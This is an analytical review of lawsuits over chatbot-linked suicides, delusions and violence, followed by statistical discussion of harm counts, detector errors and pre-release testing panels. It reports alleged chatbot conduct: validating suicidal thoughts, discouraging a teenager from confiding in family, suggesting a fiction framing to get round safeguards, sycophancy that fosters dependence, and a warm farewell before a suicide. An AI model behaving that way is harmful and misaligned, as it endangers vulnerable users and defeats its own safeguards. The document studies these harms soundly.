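Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The main allegations, according to the parents' law firm (Edelson PC, 2026), are that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions.

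The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged two or three messages a week in Adam's chats for self-harm in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April, for a total of 377. If this is right, the company already had software that could detect his deterioration but lacked an effective response. The rise in flags does not show what caused the deterioration, because flags would also have increased if Adam's condition had worsened for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT and he had told ChatGPT about it.

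The complaint also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged, as described earlier, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It was speaking about ChatGPT in general, not about what happened to Adam. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and made three arguments that are likely to recur in other cases.

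The company said Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. This matters for causation, but it is not a complete defence, because the law generally holds a wrongdoer responsible for harm to a vulnerable person even if a healthier person would have been unharmed.

OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or evading its safeguards. The parents allege that ChatGPT suggested a way around the safeguards by telling Adam it could answer if he was asking for a piece of writing. Such terms also do little to protect a teenager in distress if ChatGPT keeps answering.

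OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. By that account, the safeguards worked at least some of the time, but the conversations continued for several months while ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger.

The well-known failure of late April, when OpenAI released and soon withdrew HH, an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o, can't account for Adam's death. He died 13 days before the general release began.

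### Seven suits in one day

On 6 November 2025, seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three suits, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks allege that ChatGPT caused delusions.

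Some of the alleged failures were obvious. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the affectionate farewell ChatGPT sent Shamblin when he indicated, on the morning of his death, that it was time to end his life. It told him he "did good". A reviewer would recognise the danger of that exchange without reading the months of chats before it, though a tester might need a long conversation to produce it.

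San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, brought together twelve suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids repeated hearings on the same questions and is not a ruling on who is right.

The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their petition that the first eight cases all involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. This might point to a fault in that version, but the lawyers had a reason to emphasise the similarities, because they were trying to show that the cases were similar enough for one judge to handle. By their figures, ChatGPT also gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025, which would increase the number of cases even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

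### The private suits of 2026

In July, lawyers told the court that the number of coordinated suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Whether ChatGPT counts as a product was still in dispute, and Swift expected the litigation to take years.

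The Lebanese family, the Habibs, lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias, to suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The complaint alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. By late March he was allegedly asking whether he should kill himself. In April, according to the suit, he asked ChatGPT to help him schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it did.

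Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to a known prior illness as it did with Adam Raine, although a teenager can be ill without anyone noticing. Other details are weak evidence. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions, but both are common in any discussion of ancient ethics.

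The complaints differ greatly in how long the harmful phase lasted.

| Person | Earlier use | Alleged course |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | None on Character.AI | Withdrawal within about two months; death after ten |
| Adam Raine | None mentioned before September 2024 | Growing reliance and suicidal messages; death after seven months |
| Mathias Habib | Since 2023, without apparent problems | Decline over about three months, ending in death |
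| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Not stated in their lawyers' summary | Psychosis over several months; both recovering |

If the allegations in the Habib case hold up, they suggest that counting time from a person's first use can be misleading. A study that followed Mathias for his first year of use might have classed him as unharmed.

Most of the survivors' suits concern delusions, but some describe other harms. Paul Hebert's complaint, filed in May, focuses on psychological harm over several months in 2025 and alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide, according to Tech Observer. In another suit, which raises the question of prior illness, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and a suicide attempt, according to *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026).

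Several cases involve violence against others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions over months and validated his belief that she was a threat. His estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt that case in favour of the state one because, Daily Journal reports, he doubted the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

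In March 2026, Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google over the "mission" near Miami's airport described earlier. Gavalas had died by suicide after the mission. In April, families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI. They allege that its safety staff identified the attacker as a threat eight months before the shooting and urged the company to tell the police, but that its leaders refused. OpenAI admits that it did not alert the police, but the families' account of the internal argument is unproven.

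### The state attorneys general

States have sued OpenAI on different legal grounds. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

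Deception may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state generally has to show that a company's statements were misleading, not that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. A victory for the states would therefore be weaker evidence that long use is harmful.

Nor are eight complaints eight independent investigations. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages.

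### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a company is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence. This is why OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, quoted in The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

In Garcia's case, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, while a character's opinion about death is closer to expression. Sycophancy is harder to classify because engineers can measure and adjust it, but users encounter it only as words.

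In California, a plaintiff can try to prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The petition in the OpenAI cases lists the alleged defects as memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to continue conversations and constant availability. Experiments support parts of this list, though they did not measure suicide or psychosis. Warm models produce more attachment than cold ones, and stored profiles can increase sycophancy.

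Failure to warn is a separate claim, which requires the plaintiff to show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and that a proper warning would probably have made a difference. Mathias Habib's father says that his son would not have used ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk. OpenAI has contested such claims in a case about a shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

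### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the power of American courts to punish speech. Character.AI argued that even if software has no right to free speech, its users have a right to receive what the characters write. Judge Conway replied that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The case settled before a higher court could decide the question.

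The issue is now before another court, where the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Plaintiffs can partly avoid the First Amendment problem by challenging a feature such as memory or the lack of an age check, but not if they rely mainly on what the chatbot wrote.

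### Did the chatbot cause the death?

In California, a plaintiff generally has to persuade the jury that the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause. Causation is harder to prove after a suicide because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. Four of the November suits allege that OpenAI violated a criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving a violation would help establish negligence, but the families would still have to show that the violation led to the death.

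In cases about drugs or chemicals, lawyers often use population studies to estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular illness. If the exposure multiplies the risk by R, the share of cases among exposed people that would not otherwise have occurred is roughly

(R − 1) / R

This is 33% if R is 1.5, 50% if R is 2 and 67% if R is 3. The exposure is the more likely explanation only if it more than doubles the risk, unless facts about the individual change the estimate. No reliable estimate of R exists for chatbots and suicide, so juries will have to rely mainly on logs, medical records and expert witnesses, with the same uncertainty about prior illness as in the psychiatric case reports.

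### Logs chosen by outcome

Complaints preserve months of conversation with a person whose life was really changing. Ordinary testing does not capture this, and no ethical experiment could follow a suicidal teenager for seven months without intervening. Complaints are also a good source of test cases. For example, a tester could give a chatbot an invented history in which "coming home" has come to mean dying, and see whether the chatbot encourages the user to come home.

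Lawyers have little reason to quote conversations in which a chatbot calmed someone down, and a person whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. Simple facts in the filings also need checking. The petition in the OpenAI cases gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

The number of lawsuits also can't show how often people are harmed. The increase from 12 coordinated cases in February to 33 in December reflects publicity, lawyers' recruitment of clients and the time it takes to prepare a case, as well as any change in the rate of harm. Some people who are harmed will never sue, and some plaintiffs may have become ill for other reasons.

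Better evidence could emerge before any trial. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, the plaintiffs' lawyers can seek full conversations and internal safety records, and they expect to obtain terabytes of data. These records might show what OpenAI knew and whether the quoted messages are typical of the whole log. But to judge how much the chatbot raised the risk, researchers would also need records of similar users who came to no harm, and neither side in a lawsuit over one death has to collect them.

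## How common are severe cases, and how reliable are the counts?

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have seriously harmed. The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week, whatever the cause. Hospital records and support groups provide cases in which someone linked the harm to a chatbot, but they miss an unknown share of such cases.

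### OpenAI's weekly estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three groups of users. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The table combines OpenAI's estimates with Altman's figure.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
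|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to three million people. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

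The percentages in the first row imply that if the flagged users sent as many messages on average as other users, about one in seven of their messages that week suggested psychosis or mania. If they sent seven times as many, the share was about one in fifty.

OpenAI has since reported more than 900 million weekly users (*An update on our mental health-related work*). Applying the old percentages to the new total would be a guess, because the models and safeguards have changed. The newer company figures measure other things. OpenAI's first report on teenage use found that teenagers used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people. In October 2026, psychiatrists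 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center still compared their own estimate with OpenAI's from a year earlier.

### Why these are not rates of harm

OpenAI's software looks for signs of psychosis in what people write. It would probably count a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and tells ChatGPT about his voices, even if ChatGPT persuades him to call his psychiatrist. It might miss a woman who calmly drafts letters about a secret code in her electricity bills.

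Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom of mental illness. For comparison, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist quoted by UCSF (2026), has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic.

To estimate harm, OpenAI would need a comparison group, such as similar people who don't use ChatGPT or the same people before they started, but it gave none. An earlier weekly rate would also help, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI could estimate an earlier rate by running its current software on older chats, if it has kept them.

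The general population might seem an obvious comparison, but the periods have to match. Surveys often report how many people had a condition in the past year, while OpenAI's figure covers one week. For a condition that comes in episodes,

share ill in a given week ≈ share with an episode in a year × average length in weeks / 52

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5% of a population has an episode each year and the average episode lasts eight weeks. Then about 0.08% are ill in any one week. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% is close to that, but comparing it with the yearly 0.5% would make ChatGPT users look seven times less likely to have an episode than other people. With eight-week episodes, 560,000 people in a week would mean about 3.6 million over a year.

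Even over the same period, the rate found in ChatGPT messages is hard to compare with the rate in the population. Surveys that diagnose people by interview will find cases that never show up in messages. ChatGPT's users also differ from the population in age, and illness may make people more or less likely to use the app. A rate equal to or higher than the population's would therefore not show whether ChatGPT causes harm.

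### False alarms

Rare conditions are hard to count even with good software. Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users really are psychotic or manic in a given week, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 are true cases, and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people. The share of flagged users who are true cases is

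630 / (630 + 9,993) = 5.9%

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the 70 missed cases do.

| Others wrongly flagged | False alarms per million users | Flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 86% |

These error rates are hypothetical, since OpenAI gave none for its own detector. But a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1.06% of users, about fifteen times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI must therefore have used a much more precise method or corrected its count for false alarms. The standard correction is

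true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives back 0.07%, but the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the company believed the rate was 1% but it was really 1.05%, the true share would be about 0.01%. If it was really 0.95%, the true share would be 0.13%. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases. It calls the figures its best current estimates. NPR could not independently verify the 0.07% (Peoria Public Radio, 2026).

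A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more people. OpenAI's alerts to parents require more certainty than a statistical count, so they may be missing many. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have ended before then. The testers said some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, Geo News reports.

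A count can depend as much on the definition used as on the detector. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by McBain and colleagues, who ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They counted 0.21% of the conversations as being about mental health when the definition required an identifiable person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough.

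In a test on 370 conversations that people had labelled, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the negative conversations, and 67% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about one in ten conversations in the test sample was a true case. A 5% false-alarm rate across the whole collection would produce about 31,000 false alarms, slightly more than the entire broad count. Either the classifier had a lower false-alarm rate on ordinary chats than on the test sample, or much of the 4.90% is error.

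### What psychiatric records contain

Doctors' notes avoid part of this problem, because a clinician has met the patient. The Danish study mentioned earlier searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University reports that chatbot use seemed to have made a mental illness worse in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms.

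Bergson, Vassall and colleagues carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt, in Tennessee, for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They looked for AI-related words in the notes of people who had received mental health care, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes.

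| Source | What it counts | Among whom | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages | ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.07% |
| Aarhus University | Notes suggesting harm of any kind | Psychiatric patients | About 33 months | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Notes suggesting worsened psychosis | People receiving mental health care | About 40 months | 0.013% |

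The match between the first two rows is a coincidence, since a share of patients over three years need not equal a share of messages in a week. Bergson and colleagues nonetheless write that their 0.013% of patients converges with OpenAI's estimates, which include 0.01% of messages.

Both hospital figures are probably too low. A case is counted only if the person seeks care, the chatbot comes up in conversation, staff write it down and the note contains a word used in the search. If half of affected patients mentioned the chatbot and staff recorded half of those conversations, three-quarters of the cases would be missing. The Danish search would also have missed a note that mentioned only Replika. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls its cases the tip of the iceberg. He also thinks part of the rise over time reflects greater awareness among staff, so these records are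 no more reliable for the trend than for the number of cases.

The count may also include some cases that don't belong in it, because the raters had only the notes to judge whether chatbot use had made things worse.

In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who had used AI for ordinary purposes and 29% of those who only had delusions about it. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but doctors may also ask more about recent events when a patient first becomes psychotic.

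A person who has a first psychotic episode may already have been unwell. Of the 28 people, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 with a first episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. These numbers fit the view that chatbots mostly worsen an illness that has already begun, although the researchers had no clinically validated scale for classifying the cases.

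### What support groups can count

The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by late 2025, according to a news report cited by Chandra and colleagues. They also cite press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Michigan Public (2026) put the group's membership at around 200, but that figure includes friends and relatives and is not a count of cases.

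A support group can show that a problem exists, which products it involves and what people go through. Many of the members' stories are about ChatGPT, but some are about Gemini or Claude. The group also helped Moore and colleagues find people willing to share their chats.

Like the number of lawsuits, the group's case count depends partly on publicity, so researchers can't use it to calculate a rate. One member, James, found the group through a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, one of its co-founders. Adding the group's cases to those from courts and the press could also count the same person more than once. Brooks could be counted three times, because he is also suing OpenAI and has been covered in newspapers.

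### From snapshots to evidence over time

If OpenAI found 0.07% again next week, the figure wouldn't show whether these were the same 560,000 people, still ill, or different ones. Shah and Morrin conclude from their own case that only longitudinal studies of whole populations can show how often such harms occur. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) also argues for tracking users over days or weeks, including signs such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people.

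The simplest step would be for companies to track accounts over time. A company could take everyone who joined in March, exclude those who showed signs of delusion in their first weeks, and count how many of the rest develop signs by September. It could also check whether heavy use came before or after the signs. Message times could suggest who had stopped sleeping. But if a user stops sending messages, the company wouldn't know whether they had lost interest, recovered or gone into hospital.

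Tracking accounts over time makes users more likely to be wrongly flagged. With a 1% false-alarm rate each week and independent errors, a user has a 41% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a novelist writing about a cult. The company would in effect keep a psychiatric file on each user, and many of the files would be wrong. Tools that report only totals reduce this privacy risk. Anthropic used one such tool, Clio, to study conversations with Claude and found that people's tone usually becomes more positive during a supportive conversation. But to learn how the same people are doing three months later, a company has to keep some link between their chats.

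Following accounts over time does not establish what caused a change. A company could test whether the model was responsible by keeping a random group of users on the older model for several months after releasing a new one. A difference between the groups in this longer version of an ordinary A/B test would be evidence that the two models affect users differently, but it would not show whether using either model is worse than using none.

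To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% in a given week, a company with a perfect detector would need about 2.4 million people in each group. With the imperfect detector described above, it would need about 43 million, because false alarms in both groups would hide the difference. Hardly anyone but a company with 800 million users could do this. The comparison would need little data beyond what following accounts already requires, but it would put millions of people in a mental health experiment, probably without their realising it. If the older model turned out to be more dangerous, the company would also have kept people on it.

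With health records, researchers would have a diagnosis instead of a guess based on someone's messages, and could check whether the illness began before the chatbot use. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford planned to begin comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records in 2026. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, UCSF reports. The study could show how chatbot use relates to the course of an illness, but it can't show whether chatbot use makes people ill, because it includes only patients.

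Requiring consent protects participants but skews the sample, because a person who believes doctors are conspiring against him is unlikely to sign the form. This design also carries the greatest privacy risk. A leak would expose a person's diagnosis and everything they confided, and the chats describe partners, children and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Researchers could limit the damage by extracting only dates and coded signs, then deleting the text.

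How well the counts can be checked depends on who has access to the data. Tech Policy Press blames much of the gap in knowledge on the deliberate opacity of technology companies. Outside researchers could check a detector's errors on a random sample of chats and recount the cases under other definitions, which would be valuable given the 23-fold difference that McBain and colleagues found. But more strangers would then read intimate conversations. Some already do inside OpenAI, where a former member of a small review team felt as though she read people's diaries for a living, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Researchers could instead send their software to the company and receive only totals, but someone would still have to read a sample of chats to find out how often the software is wrong.

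## Could an opt-in panel detect these harms before release?

An opt-in panel is a group of volunteers who use a model before its general release and let researchers observe or survey them. A panel of a few thousand people could show within a month that a new model makes users noticeably more attached than the old one. Detecting an increase in psychosis or suicide would take a panel of tens of thousands to millions.

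### OpenAI's alpha phase

In May 2025, after withdrawing the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it planned "in some cases" to add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would give it direct feedback before a launch. Such feedback covers only what users notice and choose to report, and someone who is becoming dependent on a model may only praise it.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI carried out the plan. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to its models up to May 2026 without mentioning an alpha phase. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 describe several beta tests, but these tested features, such as exchanging text messages with an agent. The company may have run a panel without announcing it.

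OpenAI's other early-access programmes have different purposes. The "Alpha models" that appeared briefly in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by accident, were versions of its agent, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025). OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invites safety and security researchers to apply. The 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 was open only to selected organisations, not individual users, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that the US government had asked for the restriction.

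Early access can reveal attachment even when nobody is looking for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers with early access to ChatGPT's advanced voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. A small group can be enough to notice a reaction that many people share, though rare reactions are much harder to catch.

### How many people it takes to see one case

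If a harm affects a share p of users during the test, each volunteer has a chance of 1 − p of escaping it. All n volunteers escape it with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second column of this table applies the formula to a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people.

| Volunteers | Chance of at least one case | Highest plausible rate if no case appears |
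|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 333 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column uses the "rule of three". If no case appears among n people, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the rate p that would produce this result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Both calculations assume that volunteers face the same risk as later users, that one person's case doesn't affect another's, and that researchers recognise every case.

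A trial that finds no harm can still miss harm that would affect many people. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Of the 1,996 people who used the chatbot at least once, none pressed it except to report technical problems. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of reported harm is 3/1,996, or 0.15%, which would be 1.2 million people among 800 million users. That bound covers only harm that people recognise and report, and someone in a delusional spiral would be unlikely to press the button.

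### Why one case proves little

Some volunteers will become ill during any test, whatever the model does. If OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% applied to a panel of 30,000, about 21 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week.

Even a suicide during the test could be a coincidence. About 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year in the United States. At that rate, a panel of 30,000 has a 28% chance of at least one suicide in four weeks even if the model has no effect. A company that cancelled a release after any suicide would therefore cancel more than a quarter of harmless models. Researchers might learn from the chat log what the chatbot contributed, but they need a comparison group to tell whether the new model increased the number of suicides.

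### Comparing two groups

In the simplest design, researchers randomly give half the volunteers the new model and the other half the current one. If p₁ is the share of people who have the outcome with the current model and p₂ the share with the new one, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 sets two-sided significance at 5%, meaning that two equally safe models would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets statistical power at 80%, so the study would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five.

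| Outcome | Current model | New model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency profile after four weeks | 21% | 25.35% (a rise of 4.35 points, not a doubling) | About 1,500 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% | 0.14% (a doubling) | About 33,600 |
| Suicide within four weeks | 1.07 per 100,000 | 2.15 per 100,000 (a doubling) | About 2.2 million |

The first row uses a difference of 4.35 percentage points, which is 1/23, from the number needed to harm of 23 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.189) / 0.0435², or about 1,470 people in each group. The trial had only about 800 people with warm versions and 800 with cold ones, so it had little more than an even chance of detecting this difference in a two-sided test. The third row converts the yearly suicide rate to four weeks (14 × 28/365 = 1.07).

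When an outcome is rare, the formula for a doubling simplifies to about 23.5/p₁. The study must therefore be large enough to produce, on average, about 24 cases with the current model and 47 with the new one, however rare the outcome is. In the last row, the outcome is suicide, and no ethics board would approve a trial that needed about 70 volunteers to die that way.

These figures assume perfect detection, no dropout, one comparison planned in advance, and volunteers who use only the model they were given. They also assume a large effect, a doubling of the rate. Detecting a 50% increase, from 0.07% to 0.105%, would require about 112,000 people in each group.

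### Who volunteers

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but not representative of later users. Sewell Setzer, Mathias Habib and Adam Raine were all under 18, so a panel of adults would have excluded them. Early tests are often for adults only. For example, only Pro subscribers aged 18 and over were eligible for OpenAI's October 2026 beta of a feature that suggests the user's next message.

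Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies evaluate AI systems as if every user were a typical adult, although the young and the old are the most vulnerable. They propose a map of risks by age based on reported incidents, but they did not measure those risks. Even so, a panel without children or very old people can't show how a model affects them.

Volunteer bias can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI. A panel of enthusiasts might therefore overrepresent people at risk of dependence. But people with paranoid beliefs may refuse to join, just as they might refuse to join a study of health records.

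A panel may also include too few heavy users. Suppose a new model doubles the rate of psychosis among the heaviest tenth of users and has no effect on anyone else. If heavy users start with the same risk as others, the overall rate rises only from 0.07% to 0.077%. As calculated earlier, detecting that increase takes about 2.4 million people per group. A study that limits everyone to ten minutes a day, as a short trial might for safety, could miss the effect completely.

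### Who leaves, and what changes during the study

If a share d of volunteers drops out, researchers must recruit n / (1 − d) people to finish with n. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91.2% of those who started using the chatbot completed the study. At that rate, researchers must recruit about 1,650 people per group to finish with 1,500. With losses like those in the year-long Character.AI study, they must recruit about 4,000.

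Recruiting more people does not correct the bias if those who become ill are more likely to leave. If half of the people who become ill stop answering in both groups, the new model's users still report twice as many cases, but the study needs about twice as many people to detect the difference. If people who become ill are more likely to leave the new model's group than the other group, perhaps because the model has encouraged them to distrust outsiders, the increase could disappear from the results.

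More volunteers can't fully make up for a short study either. Ten thousand people over four weeks provide the same total amount of use as a thousand people over forty weeks, but if a harm usually appears after three months, only the longer study can find it. The complaints over the deaths of Setzer and Raine describe seven months or more of use beforehand.

ChatGPT's models rarely stay unchanged for that long. In 2026, OpenAI altered or replaced ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" model on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March and 16 March. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports another replacement in May. GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users in August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). GPT-6 followed in October.

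The live product would have changed twice during a four-week study that began on 20 February. A company could avoid this by keeping two fixed versions available to the panel. But a seven-month study that began in January would have reported its results after three successors had replaced the model it tested. Those results would still be useful if they were about a feature the successors shared, such as memory or a warm manner.

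### Recruiting people at higher risk

A study needs fewer people if the outcome is more common among them. If researchers recruited people whose weekly rate of psychosis or mania was 0.7%, ten times OpenAI's estimate, they could detect a doubling of that rate with about 3,300 people per group instead of 33,600. Recruiting heavy users also reduces the number needed when the extra risk falls mainly on them.

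However, this works only if the chatbot multiplies people's existing risk. It might instead add the same amount to everyone's risk, such as 0.07 percentage points. The rate in the high-risk group would then rise from 0.7% to 0.77%, and the study would need about 234,000 people per group, seven times as many as a study of the general population would need. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

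Recruiting people with a history of psychosis also exposes the most vulnerable users to a model that might make them ill. Working with people who already see a clinician is safer. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching tool for use between therapy sessions. Licensed therapists tested it first, and the developers then ran a pilot with therapy clients before wider release. This is an example of careful staging, but the pilot assessed engagement and clients' experience, so it isn't evidence that a pilot can find rare harms.

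### Measuring early signs instead

Another way to need fewer people is to measure something more common that is likely to come before the harm. Researchers call this a surrogate measure. Lost sleep might be a surrogate for mania, and separation distress for dependence. For an average score on a questionnaire, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. That is about 1,570 people for a difference of 0.1 and 390 for a difference of 0.2, which a company could easily recruit.

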